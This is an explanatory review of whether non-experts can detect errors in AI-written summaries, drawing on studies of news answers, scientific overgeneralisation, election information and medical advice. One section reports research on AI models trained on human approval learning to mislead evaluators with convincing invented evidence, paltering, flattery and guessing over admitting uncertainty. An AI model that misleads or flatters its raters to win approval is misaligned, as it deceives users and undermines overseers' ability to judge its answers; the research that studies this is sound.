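# Whether non-experts can check AI summaries of unfamiliar topics, and what this means for productivity claims

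## What it takes to check a summary

An AI summary is a short account of a document or subject that a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini writes on request. These chatbots run on large language models, which learn patterns from large collections of text and use them to produce new text. People ask for summaries of research papers, contracts, medical records and subjects they have never studied, and the usual advice is to check the result before relying on it. Summarizing is also one of the uses people have in mind when they say that AI saves time. How much time it saves depends partly on whether readers can check the summaries and how long checking takes.

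In April 2026 Sam Illingworth, a researcher who uses poetry to communicate science, asked Claude to summarise a research paper Illingworth had written with Kirsten Jack. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), which Illingworth published that November, recounts that the summary included a finding that poetry improves memory by 27%. The paper contains no such finding. The summary also gave the year of publication as 2019 instead of 2018. Illingworth noticed only because of having written the paper. The summary read well and sounded like an abstract, and a figure as precise as 27% makes a sentence seem checked. Illingworth wrote that with somebody else's paper, there would have been no way of knowing from the summary alone.

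Almost anyone with the paper open could have found the error by searching for "27%". In *Rhyme and reason*, Illingworth and Jack describe poetry workshops with two community groups, one in Manchester for people with mental health needs and one in Bristol for refugees and people seeking asylum. They analysed the poems through interpretive phenomenology, a method for exploring how people experience the world, and state that they did not try to demonstrate any change in the participants' behaviour. A reader needs no training in climate science or poetry to see that a percentage gain in memory doesn't belong in such a study.

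Illingworth was an expert on this one paper. A non-expert here is a reader who lacks the background knowledge to judge claims in the subject at hand, whatever they know about other subjects. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne treats expertise as relative to a field at a particular time. On his account, an expert has enough of the field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel prizes but was wrong about medicine when he claimed that very large doses of vitamin C treat cancer and cure colds.

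Many questions also span several fields. The cause of the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous involves palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, so a specialist in any one of them would read parts of a summary as a non-expert. Allchin (2021) observes in *Who Speaks for Science?* that nobody masters all the fields that contribute to the evidence on climate change, not even the scientists who produce that evidence. A physician who asks a chatbot about tax law is likewise a non-expert on that question.

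### Summaries of a document and summaries of a topic

People use the word "summary" for two tasks. A user can supply a document and ask for a shorter version, or can name a topic and let the chatbot write from its training or a web search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, scores the use of a supplied document separately from the recall of facts from memory, because a model that does well at one may struggle with the other. Among the models of late 2025, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62% on answers that had to stay within a supplied document and 31% on difficult factual questions from memory. OpenAI's o3 scored 36% and 57%. Later models have replaced both, but a user's good experience with one task is still weak evidence about the other.

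Illingworth does not say whether Claude had the text of the paper or only its title. If it had the text, Claude misreported the paper when it gave the 27% figure. If it had only the title, it was in effect writing about a topic, and the user may not have realised this.

To check a summary of a document, a reader needs the document, some time, and enough understanding to follow the relevant passage. Checking names, dates and figures takes little understanding, but catching other errors takes more. Illingworth reports that invented references have become rare in recent use and that the common error is now the overclaim, in which the summary cites a real source but overstates its findings, for instance by presenting a correlation as a cause. A reader who doesn't know what kind of study can establish a cause can miss this even with the right page open.

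A summary of a topic has no single document to check it against. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a user would have to check when a chatbot has searched for material: whether the answer follows from the retrieved evidence, whether the system retrieved the right evidence, and whether that evidence is true. The paper presents a tool that lets food scientists inspect the facts a chatbot has drawn from a database. In one example, a user asks why spinach is good for gout. The system looks up gout but fails to recognise spinach as something to look up, and the only visible sign is a missing row in a table. After watching six people with food-science experience use the tool, Lee and colleagues concluded that nobody can verify information that is missing both from what the system retrieved and from what the user knows. The study was small, but this conclusion hardly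 depends on the number of participants.

When a chatbot writes from training alone, there are no retrieved sources to inspect, so the reader has to find evidence, which should be independent of whatever the chatbot used. Participants in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), a study of how people understand Microsoft's Copilot, often sought confirmation from the same search engines they believed Copilot was using. If they were right, Copilot and the search results might agree only because both relied on the same web page.

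### Faithful, true and complete

A summary is faithful when it contains only what its source contains, whether or not the source is true. Researchers on automatic summarisation have long distinguished faithfulness from truth. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) separates content that distorts the source from content that adds to it, and reports that most of this unfaithful content was false for the systems of that time, but some was true. In an example from *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021), a program wrote that an event involved three fugitives. The number was correct, but the source did not give it.

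A summary can also be faithful but false, if its source is wrong. A faithful summary of Pauling's views on vitamin C would leave its reader believing that large doses treat cancer. More ordinary documents contain errors too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections with transcripts of the consultations, and by their strict standard found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Comparing a summary with such a note line by line can show whether the summary is faithful, but checking whether it is true requires evidence from outside the note.

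A summary can also be faithful and true but still mislead by leaving out something important. Such omissions are common. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations of AI summaries of patient records now find omission more often than any other failure. It is also the hardest fault for a non-expert to notice, because a doubtful reader can look up a false statement, whereas an omission, as Fox and colleagues observe, leaves no text to point at.

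To measure completeness, researchers first list what a text should contain. For their questions about images, Cheng and colleagues had people list the essential facts of a good answer, then scored each response separately on whether it covered those facts and whether it contradicted anything. Fox and colleagues found that AI models also need this step. They gave AI judges a consultation transcript with two versions of a clinical note, one intact and one with a planted flaw, and measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was a missing fact. Rewording the question did not make the judges detect omissions reliably enough to be useful. Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one helped,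 though many omissions still went undetected.

A person with the source document could work through it in the same way. Physicians may not need to, since Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which reviewing physicians caught omissions at about the same rate as objective errors. This suggests that omissions aren't hard for everyone to catch. But physicians know what a clinical note should contain, while a non-expert reading about an unfamiliar topic has neither that kind of knowledge nor the source. Allchin similarly concludes that people who read science news without long experience in the field cannot tell whether the evidence presented is complete.

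Readers also don't notice when information is missing. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 people in the United States to advise a school that was running out of water on whether to merge with another school or stay separate. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and the arguments for only one side. Although they had about half the information, they rated it as just as adequate as the control group did and felt just as competent to decide. They were also more confident in their advice, scoring 71 on a 100-point scale compared with the control group's 65.

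Compared with the control group, readers who saw only the case for merging were 33 percentage points more likely to advise a merger, and readers who saw only the case against were 32 points less likely. By that measure, the omissions were material errors, meaning false, distorted or missing points that would change what a reader concludes or does. The scenario was hypothetical, the text was not an AI summary, and a deliberately one-sided article is a harsher test than most summaries would be. Still, the result doesn't seem to depend on who wrote the text. Consumer researchers call the same tendency omission neglect. A cue can correct it, as *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* notes, but someone has to know that the cue is needed.

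### Checking and plausibility judgement

Checking means comparing a summary's claims with evidence outside the summary. A reader who decides from the text alone whether it seems right is making a plausibility judgement. The two are easy to confuse because both involve reading carefully and deciding whether the summary is right.

Judging a summary by its plausibility can work well for experts. *AI summary 'trashed author's work' and took weeks to be corrected*, in Times Higher Education, describes AI-generated questions and answers that misstated the measurements in a study by a researcher named Williams-Hoffman. She explained that three measurements would be nowhere near enough to support the study's conclusions, and that she would throw out any paper in her field that analysed only three samples. A colleague in the same field would presumably have questioned that number too, but an outsider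 may not know that three is too few. Outsiders are mostly limited to checking whether a summary is consistent with itself. Ballantyne points out that recognising a contradiction between someone's statements may take no knowledge of the field, but the summary of Illingworth's paper contained no such contradiction.

Readers can also misjudge their own ability to evaluate a claim. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes earlier experiments in which non-experts read arguments about medical questions, written in either technical or everyday language. Readers of the easy versions agreed more with the claims, trusted their own judgement more and felt less need to ask an expert, although the questions were equally complex. In a new experiment with 43 students, ease of reading had this effect only when the text agreed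 with what the students already believed. Readers who accept that they cannot judge a claim directly can instead ask whom to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman took up this problem when he asked how laypeople can judge experts.

### Measuring how well a reader checks

Suppose a summary contains 100 statements, 10 of which are wrong, and a reader marks the ones they think are wrong. The detection rate is the share of wrong statements the reader marks, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct statements they mark. Overall accuracy, the share of all 100 statements the reader classifies correctly, is a poor score.

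| Reader | Wrong statements marked (of 10) | Correct statements marked (of 90) | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Marks everything | 10 | 90 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Marks half of each kind by chance | 5 | 45 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Checks with some skill | 7 | 9 | 70% | 10% | 88% |

Suppose 10 of a summary's 100 statements are wrong. A reader who accepts every statement is 90% accurate but catches no errors. A reader who catches seven of the errors but also marks nine correct statements as wrong is 88% accurate. The detection rate, or share of errors caught, is also misleading on its own, because anyone can reach 100% by marking every statement as wrong. Marking statements at random produces, on average, a detection rate equal to the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct statements marked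 as wrong. A detection rate is therefore evidence of skill only to the extent that it exceeds the false alarm rate.

Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the same reasoning to tests of how well people work with AI, and warn that a test which scores only the errors caught rewards suspicion. They work for an institute that is developing such a test commercially, but the mathematics is standard signal detection theory, the study of how to pick out a signal from noise. It also yields a rule for when a reader should mark a statement. The reader asks how many times likelier the evidence in hand would be if the statement were wrong than if it were correct, and marks the statement when that ratio exceeds a threshold:

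threshold = (share correct ÷ share wrong) × (value of leaving a correct statement alone + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of catching an error + cost of missing one)

In the example, the first factor is 90 ÷ 10, or 9. If missing an error is as bad as raising a false alarm, the reader should mark a statement only on evidence at least nine times as likely to appear when the statement is wrong as when it is correct. If catching errors matters nine times as much as avoiding false alarms, the threshold falls to 1, and any evidence that favours error is enough. In a better summary, with one wrong statement in 100, the first factor rises to 99. A non-expert reading only the summary often has little more than a vague sense that something is off, which will seldom meet such a threshold. Searching Illingworth and Jack's paper and finding no "27%" is strong enough evidence to meet it easily.

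Both rates count marks on statements in the summary, so neither measures how many missing points readers notice. To measure that, a researcher needs an expert to list what the summary should have contained.

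## The errors AI summaries contain

A careful reader can notice some errors in a summary without looking anything up, because they are inconsistent with the rest of the text. But most errors read like the correct statements around them.

### Six kinds of error, from most to least visible

Readers can sometimes spot outdated facts, either because they follow the news or because the answer contradicts itself. In May 2025, a month after Pope Francis died, Copilot answered that the current pope was Francis and added that he had died on 21 April. ChatGPT also named Francis as pope but left out his death, so its answer did not contradict itself. Both answers appear in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC on how chatbots handle the news.

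Invented facts can stand out if they don't fit their surroundings, as the 27% gain in memory did for Illingworth, but many do fit. When the BBC asked Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, the answer listed key quotes, including a bland statement about supporting employees attributed to a city council spokesperson. The BBC could not find that quote in the cited article or anywhere else.

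An altered detail is harder to suspect because most of the sentence is right. Gemini wrote that a change in British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes. The law banned selling and supplying them, so a shop that sold one would be breaking the law, but the customer who bought it would not.

AI summaries can attribute a true statement to the wrong source. Bednar (2025), in *GenAI summaries of articles*, compared GPT's summaries of seven articles and five books with the originals and listed 39 errors. One summary wrongly credited a warning about hacked heart-pacing devices to an article on the cybersecurity of medical equipment. Bednar points to a 2014 Reuters report as an original source for the warning. Another summary cited a review of cyber threats in healthcare for its remarks on phishing, which the review never mentions. Bednar chose these examples to illustrate the problem,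 so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. Such errors are hard to confirm. Bednar knew the subject and still went through the source more than three times for each one.

Readers can miss an overgeneralised finding even with the source open. A clinical trial concluded that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 summarised this by calling dulaglutide an effective and safe treatment option for these patients. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) cite this summary as an example of overgeneralisation in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. The summary gets the drug, the patients and the direction of the effect right, but it omits the doses, the time limit and the comparison with a placebo. It also calls the drug safe, which the trial's stated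 conclusion did not.

Omissions leave no trace in a summary. When the Italian broadcaster Rai asked Copilot what NATO does, Copilot based its answer on a 2022 video and a 2014 article. Rai's reviewer thought the answer would have been fine the day after the 2022 meeting that the video covered. Three years later, it lacked necessary context about NATO and Ukraine, but a reader who didn't already know that context had no reason to notice it was missing.

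### Answers about the news

The EBU and BBC examples come from a test involving 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they put 30 real audience questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages, and asked the chatbots to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists judged the answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact. They judged about 3,000 answers, including answers to extra questions on local topics, but the published percentages cover only the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

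The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, though not all of these answers were false. Sourcing was the most common fault, with 31% of answers having serious problems such as a missing link or a link to a page that did not contain the claim. Major accuracy problems affected 20%, and 14% gave too little context for a non-expert to understand the matter. Gemini accounted for much of the total. It had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three chatbots, mainly because 72% of its answers had serious sourcing problems. The four chatbots had similar rates of major accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%.

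The share of answers with significant issues also varied by question. Excluding sourcing issues, it was 9% for how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 47% for how many people the Myanmar earthquake had killed, a figure that had kept changing in news reports.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so the EBU could compare the BBC's results from the two rounds. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough because the first round covered 362 answers and the second 237, and the method changed slightly. It may understate the improvement, because the first round used paid versions of three of the chatbots and the second used free versions.

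These figures describe old models. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, both since replaced. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they ask in the same report for more control over how chatbots use their work. Still, their reviewers published many of the faulty answers next to the sources, and errors like the two about the pope are matters of fact.

### Correct answers that are hard to check

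Google's AI Overviews, the short AI-written answers above its search results, have become more accurate, but the pages they link to fully support the correct answers less often. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to test them. It published the results in April 2026, in an article that also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when the system used Gemini 2, and repeated them in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers not fully supported by their linked pages rose from 37% to 56%.

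A citation supports a claim if the linked page backs it up. Oumi's two measurements together imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported by their links fell from about 54% in October to about 40% in February, while the share that were correct but not fully supported rose from about 31% to 51%.

Accuracy and support can change in different directions because accuracy measures whether an answer is true, while support measures whether the linked page backs it up. A stronger model may answer correctly from its training, or by combining several pages, and then link to a page that covers only part of the answer. Oumi's figures do not establish that this happened with Gemini 3, but they are consistent with it.

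A link that doesn't support an answer has become a poor sign that the answer is wrong. Even if every wrong answer in the February test had such links, they would be only 1.8 times as likely to appear with a wrong answer as with a correct one, down from 2.7 times in October. Wrong answers had also become rarer, so this ratio would have to be about 10, up from about 6, to justify marking an answer wrong, if misses and false alarms are weighted equally. A reader who finds that a link doesn't support an answer therefore still has to look elsewhere for evidence of whether the answer is true.

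Supporting pages can be wrong too. When asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google's system answered 1987. The museum opened in May 1986, as a Jamaican newspaper reported the next day. The system's three links led to a Facebook post that gave no date, a travel blog that was vague about the date, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

Google objected that the test had "serious holes". Its spokesperson said that SimpleQA, the set of questions Oumi used, contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives further reasons for caution. OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so it is harder than everyday searching. Oumi also judged the answers with its own AI system, which makes mistakes, and it did not test whether people would have found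 more correct information from ordinary search results.

SimpleQA consists of short factual questions with a single correct answer, such as a year or a name. A model that scores 91% on it could still make errors in more than 9% of its summaries, because each summary makes many statements. If each statement had a 9% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a summary with ten statements would contain at least one error about 61% of the time. Real summaries don't follow this arithmetic exactly, since most of their statements are easier than SimpleQA questions and errors tend to cluster.

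### Overgeneralised science

Peters and Chin-Yee studied summaries directly. They collected 4,900 of them from ten models, four of which were in wide use in early 2024 and six of which they tested in March 2025. The models summarised 200 abstracts from science and medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as general if it did any of the following:

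- made a claim about a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- used the present tense, so that a result about one sample became a standing fact
- recommended an action

Peters and Chin-Yee then counted how many originals and how many summaries contained general conclusions. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 did, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of those abstracts, an excess of 45. In another test, they told the models "do not introduce any inaccuracies", and the excess grew for most models.

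| Model | Excess of general conclusions per 100 medical abstracts, plain request | Excess when asked to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Across the models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a general conclusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, and none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. The cause of the effect is unknown. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that it may resemble the way people told not to think of something think of it more, but they did not test this. Users cannot assume that asking for an accurate summary will produce one.

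The measure is strict enough to count a change from "did not result in" to "does not increase", which many readers would accept from a human writer. Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether the summaries were faithful, in the sense used earlier. They did not judge whether other research justified a broader claim, so some of the summaries they counted may be true. Some changes were clearly material, though. One study reported that a procedure on the veins of the leg was safe and could be performed successfully in patients with no other surgical options. In DeepSeek's summary, the procedure became a safe and effective treatment with significant benefits for limb salvage, a difference that would matter to a patient deciding whether to have it.

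All ten models are now old, and the newer ones in the study mostly did worse than the older ones, so the trend from 2024 to 2025 can't be used to predict how models perform in late 2026. Some evidence suggests that the tendency continued in later models. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated sweeping scientific statements more highly than either laypeople or scientists did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred such statements for reporting science, while the human participants clearly disliked them.

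### Compared with human summaries

Earlier studies found that scientists and science reporters also overgeneralise results, so the fair comparison is between AI summaries and summaries written by people. Peters and Chin-Yee used NEJM Journal Watch, where medical experts summarise new articles for other doctors. The experts' summaries contained general conclusions about as often as the articles themselves. The odds of a general conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. But Journal Watch is a demanding standard, and a university press office, which has reasons to make research sound exciting, might have done much worse.

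Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison with more recent models in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models on material that included very long documents, science news and legal texts in 24 languages. For each item, three crowdworkers saw one human summary and five AI summaries in random order, without knowing which was which. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities and ranked all six.

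The crowdworkers ranked the human summary above the AI one in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and the material. On a five-point scale, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. These gaps are modest, but they are a problem for non-experts, who can easily see whether a summary is coherent but need the source to see whether it is faithful. Liu and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies, which asked people only which summary they preferred, often found AI summaries as good as human ones.

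They also broke the summaries into single claims and used four automatic methods to check each one against outside sources. The human summaries again scored higher, by average margins of 0.04 to 0.13. This result depends on what counts as an error. When the researchers compared science-news summaries only with the source document, the human versions scored below the AI average, because human writers had added background that was mostly true but not in the source. When the summaries were checked against outside knowledge, the human versions again scored higher.

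The human summaries in such collections are polished, and a busy person summarising an unfamiliar document might do worse than any of these models. The study shows that, as of the first half of 2026, leading models still fell short of good human summaries in ways that were hard to see.

### Measurements from the second half of 2026

The most recent large tests concern the US midterm elections, and most of them cover short answers instead of summaries. Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, commissioned a study of seven chatbots and AI search services that collected more than 150,000 answers to common voter questions. Its *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that, in a sample from October 2026, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The researchers separately counted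 answers that could lead someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step, a standard close to that of a material error. These made up 5.9%, so fewer than half of the faulty answers met that standard.

Claude did worst on questions about how to vote, with wrong or outdated information in about a third of its answers, compared with a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes a case in which Claude gave voter registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A voter could not tell this from the answer alone, since a wrong date looks as plausible as the right one.

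OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results from the website. The result contrasts with Claude's good record in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, but that study tested whether models stay within a text they are given, while this test required them to find the current rules. A chatbot's skill at summarising papers is therefore little reason to trust it on deadlines.

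The Washington Post ran a test closer to topic summaries, examining 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots. Wilkins (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* that ChatGPT's guide for a Missouri resident included a Senate race that was not taking place. The chatbots failed to identify the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time, and when they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time. The missing districts are less worrying because a reader can see the gap, whereas a wrong district comes with a list of real candidates whom the reader cannot vote for.

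Other recent results are better. In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported that chatbots debunked false stories roughly three-quarters of the time. It quoted an expert who said a teacher would be delighted if three-quarters of a class got the right answers with an ordinary search engine. A chatbot's error rate means little unless readers also know how often people make mistakes without it.

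Models also make fewer errors when they work from a supplied document. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (August 2026) compared models with experts on set questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro neither invented nor distorted anything in 75 answers each. The smaller GPT-5 Nano invented or distorted something in seven answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two. Because 75 answers is a small sample, the true error rate of the two models that made no errors could still be as high as about 4%. The models were also answering specific questions, which give them less choice about what to include than a summary does.

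In the same study, each model left out something that the experts had included in 64 to 68 of its 75 answers, and the larger models omitted slightly more than the smaller ones. Not all of those points would have changed a reader's conclusions. But the better models invented nothing, so their remaining errors were omissions, which non-experts are least able to notice. The models also tended to leave out the same information, so asking a second one would often not have revealed the gap.

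### How training can make errors more convincing

Developers train chatbots partly on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers receive higher predicted ratings. Raters who are short of time or knowledge will sometimes approve of an answer that only looks correct, so training rewards looking correct as well as being correct.

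In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could judge a language model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained a small model, with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right, with the passage in front of them. The evaluators were not told which answers came from before RLHF and which came from after.

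After the model's training, the share of its answers that people approved rose by 6 or 9 percentage points, depending on how the researchers had built the rating model, but the answers were hardly more correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators caught 59% of the wrong answers before training and 35% after it with one rating model, and 53% and 30% with the other. In a similar test with computer programs, ten experienced student programmers had ten minutes per program, and the share of wrong programs they caught fell from 70% to 52%. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the fall. The trained model's wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. One wrong answer, about academic publishing, included made-up quotations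 full of statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results and found major bugs that they believe made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for the model to exploit. When they reran one of the experiments with the bugs fixed, they found no support for the original claims. The 24-point drops in detection should therefore not be read as an estimate of RLHF's effect on ordinary chatbots. But Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and they note that this has happened in real products.

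There is also evidence for the incentive that is independent of those experiments. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but also made unverified claims, vague wording and paltering (misleading someone with true statements) more common. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with their existing beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model so flattering that it was unreliable.

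Training may also discourage a model from admitting that it does not know. Researchers at OpenAI, whom the EBU cites, argue that the usual tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. In the broadcasters' study the chatbots declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. A refusal is unhelpful, but a non-expert can recognise it. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini answered that none had been, and suggested that the questioner might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

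## How often non-experts catch the errors

Anyone who had followed the news would have known that Gemini was wrong about the astronauts. To find out how often people catch errors without such knowledge, researchers give them AI text with known errors and record what they do with it.

Studies of how people handle AI errors measure different things. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of such research, distinguishes scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (comparing it with another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Someone can doubt an answer and still follow it, or reject it without finding the error. The review classifies all 18 studies it lists as examining reliance, six as examining verification and two as examining scepticism. Many experiments therefore show how often errors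 ended up in people's decisions rather than how often people noticed them. Only one of the experiments described below provides the counts needed to calculate both a detection rate and a false alarm rate.

### Medical answers

In a study by Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, members of the public rated inaccurate AI answers to medical questions about as highly as doctors' answers. The researchers took 150 patient questions and the doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer the public, and had a language model answer the same questions. Four practising physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate (yes, maybe or no). The researchers used these judgements to class 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

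In one experiment, 96 people each read ten questions and their answers, without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. The answers came from a pool of 30 by doctors and 60 by the AI, of which 30 were high-accuracy and 30 low-accuracy. On average they found the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors'. They also showed a strong tendency to follow potentially harmful advice and to seek medical attention they didn't need.

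In another experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right 50% to 53% of the time, which is close to chance. This is weak evidence of how often people recognise a wrong answer, because the task was to recognise an AI's writing. The same participants said they understood the AI's answers better than the doctors'. For this, the low-accuracy AI answers scored 4.56 out of 5 and the doctors' answers 4.32. The difference may matter because Scharrer and colleagues found that readers tend to agree more with a text they find easy.

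Answers classed as "low accuracy" were not always wrong, so the main result is less damning than it sounds. The researchers gave each answer three points for every yes from a physician, two for every maybe and one for every no, and classed a total of nine or less as low accuracy. An answer with three maybes and one yes would therefore count as low accuracy even though no physician had called it inaccurate. The doctors' replies were also a weak standard in some cases. One reply, to an American football player who asked how to tape his fingers, is full of misspellings and run-on sentences. The model is also now at least two years old.

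Still, some of the AI's answers contained errors that a lay reader could hardly have noticed. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. The AI said the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. To someone who knows nothing about lungs, the AI's answer sounds like ordinary medical caution.

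A more recent study, *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), found that people often do recognise bad advice. It surveyed 115 people, mostly from Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, in August 2025. The researchers used an AI service to write 15 short exchanges between a user and a medical chatbot, three on each of five health problems. The chatbot's advice was accurate in ten exchanges and inaccurate in five. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that each piece of advice was accurate.

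The published counts are enough to calculate both rates. In the table, "marks" means that a participant disagreed that the advice was accurate. The remaining participants gave a neutral answer.

| Health problem | Detection rate (marked the wrong advice) | False alarm rate (marked the correct advice) | Accepted the wrong advice as accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 77% | 12% | 11% |
| Child with high fever | 71% | 23% | 17% |
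| Rash | 58% | 12% | 22% |
| Chest pain | 42% | 8% | 27% |
| Headache with visual disturbance | 42% | 13% | 36% |
| All five | 58% | 14% | 23% |

Participants marked wrong advice about four times as often as correct advice, so they had some skill at spotting errors, but they missed many. If a neutral answer counts as leaving the advice unmarked, they classified 77% of the advice correctly, compared with 67% for someone who accepted everything.

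Participants were least likely to detect wrong advice about chest pain and about headache with visual disturbance. More than half failed to mark the wrong advice about chest pain, which can be an emergency. With the feverish child, participants caught more of the wrong advice but also objected to more of the correct advice, so part of their success came from a greater readiness to object. However, each health problem had only one wrong answer, and the differences may come from how the AI worded it. Participants' age, experience with medical chatbots and confidence in their understanding of health information were not significantly associated with how much they trusted the advice.

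Different statistics may partly explain why these people seemed to do so much better than Shekar and colleagues' participants. Shekar and colleagues compared average ratings, while Denecke and Gabarron counted how many people objected. An AI answer can earn the same average rating as a doctor's even if a large minority of readers reject it.

The studies also obtained their wrong answers differently. In the older one, they were a model's ordinary mistakes, but Denecke and Gabarron asked an AI to write inaccurate advice, which may have contained cruder mistakes than a chatbot makes by accident. They then classified the advice as accurate or inaccurate themselves, without a clinician. They chose the five health problems because they expected participants to understand them easily. Participants were not complete non-experts on these topics, because most adults know something about heartburn and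 fever, whereas few know anything about surgery for subcutaneous emphysema.

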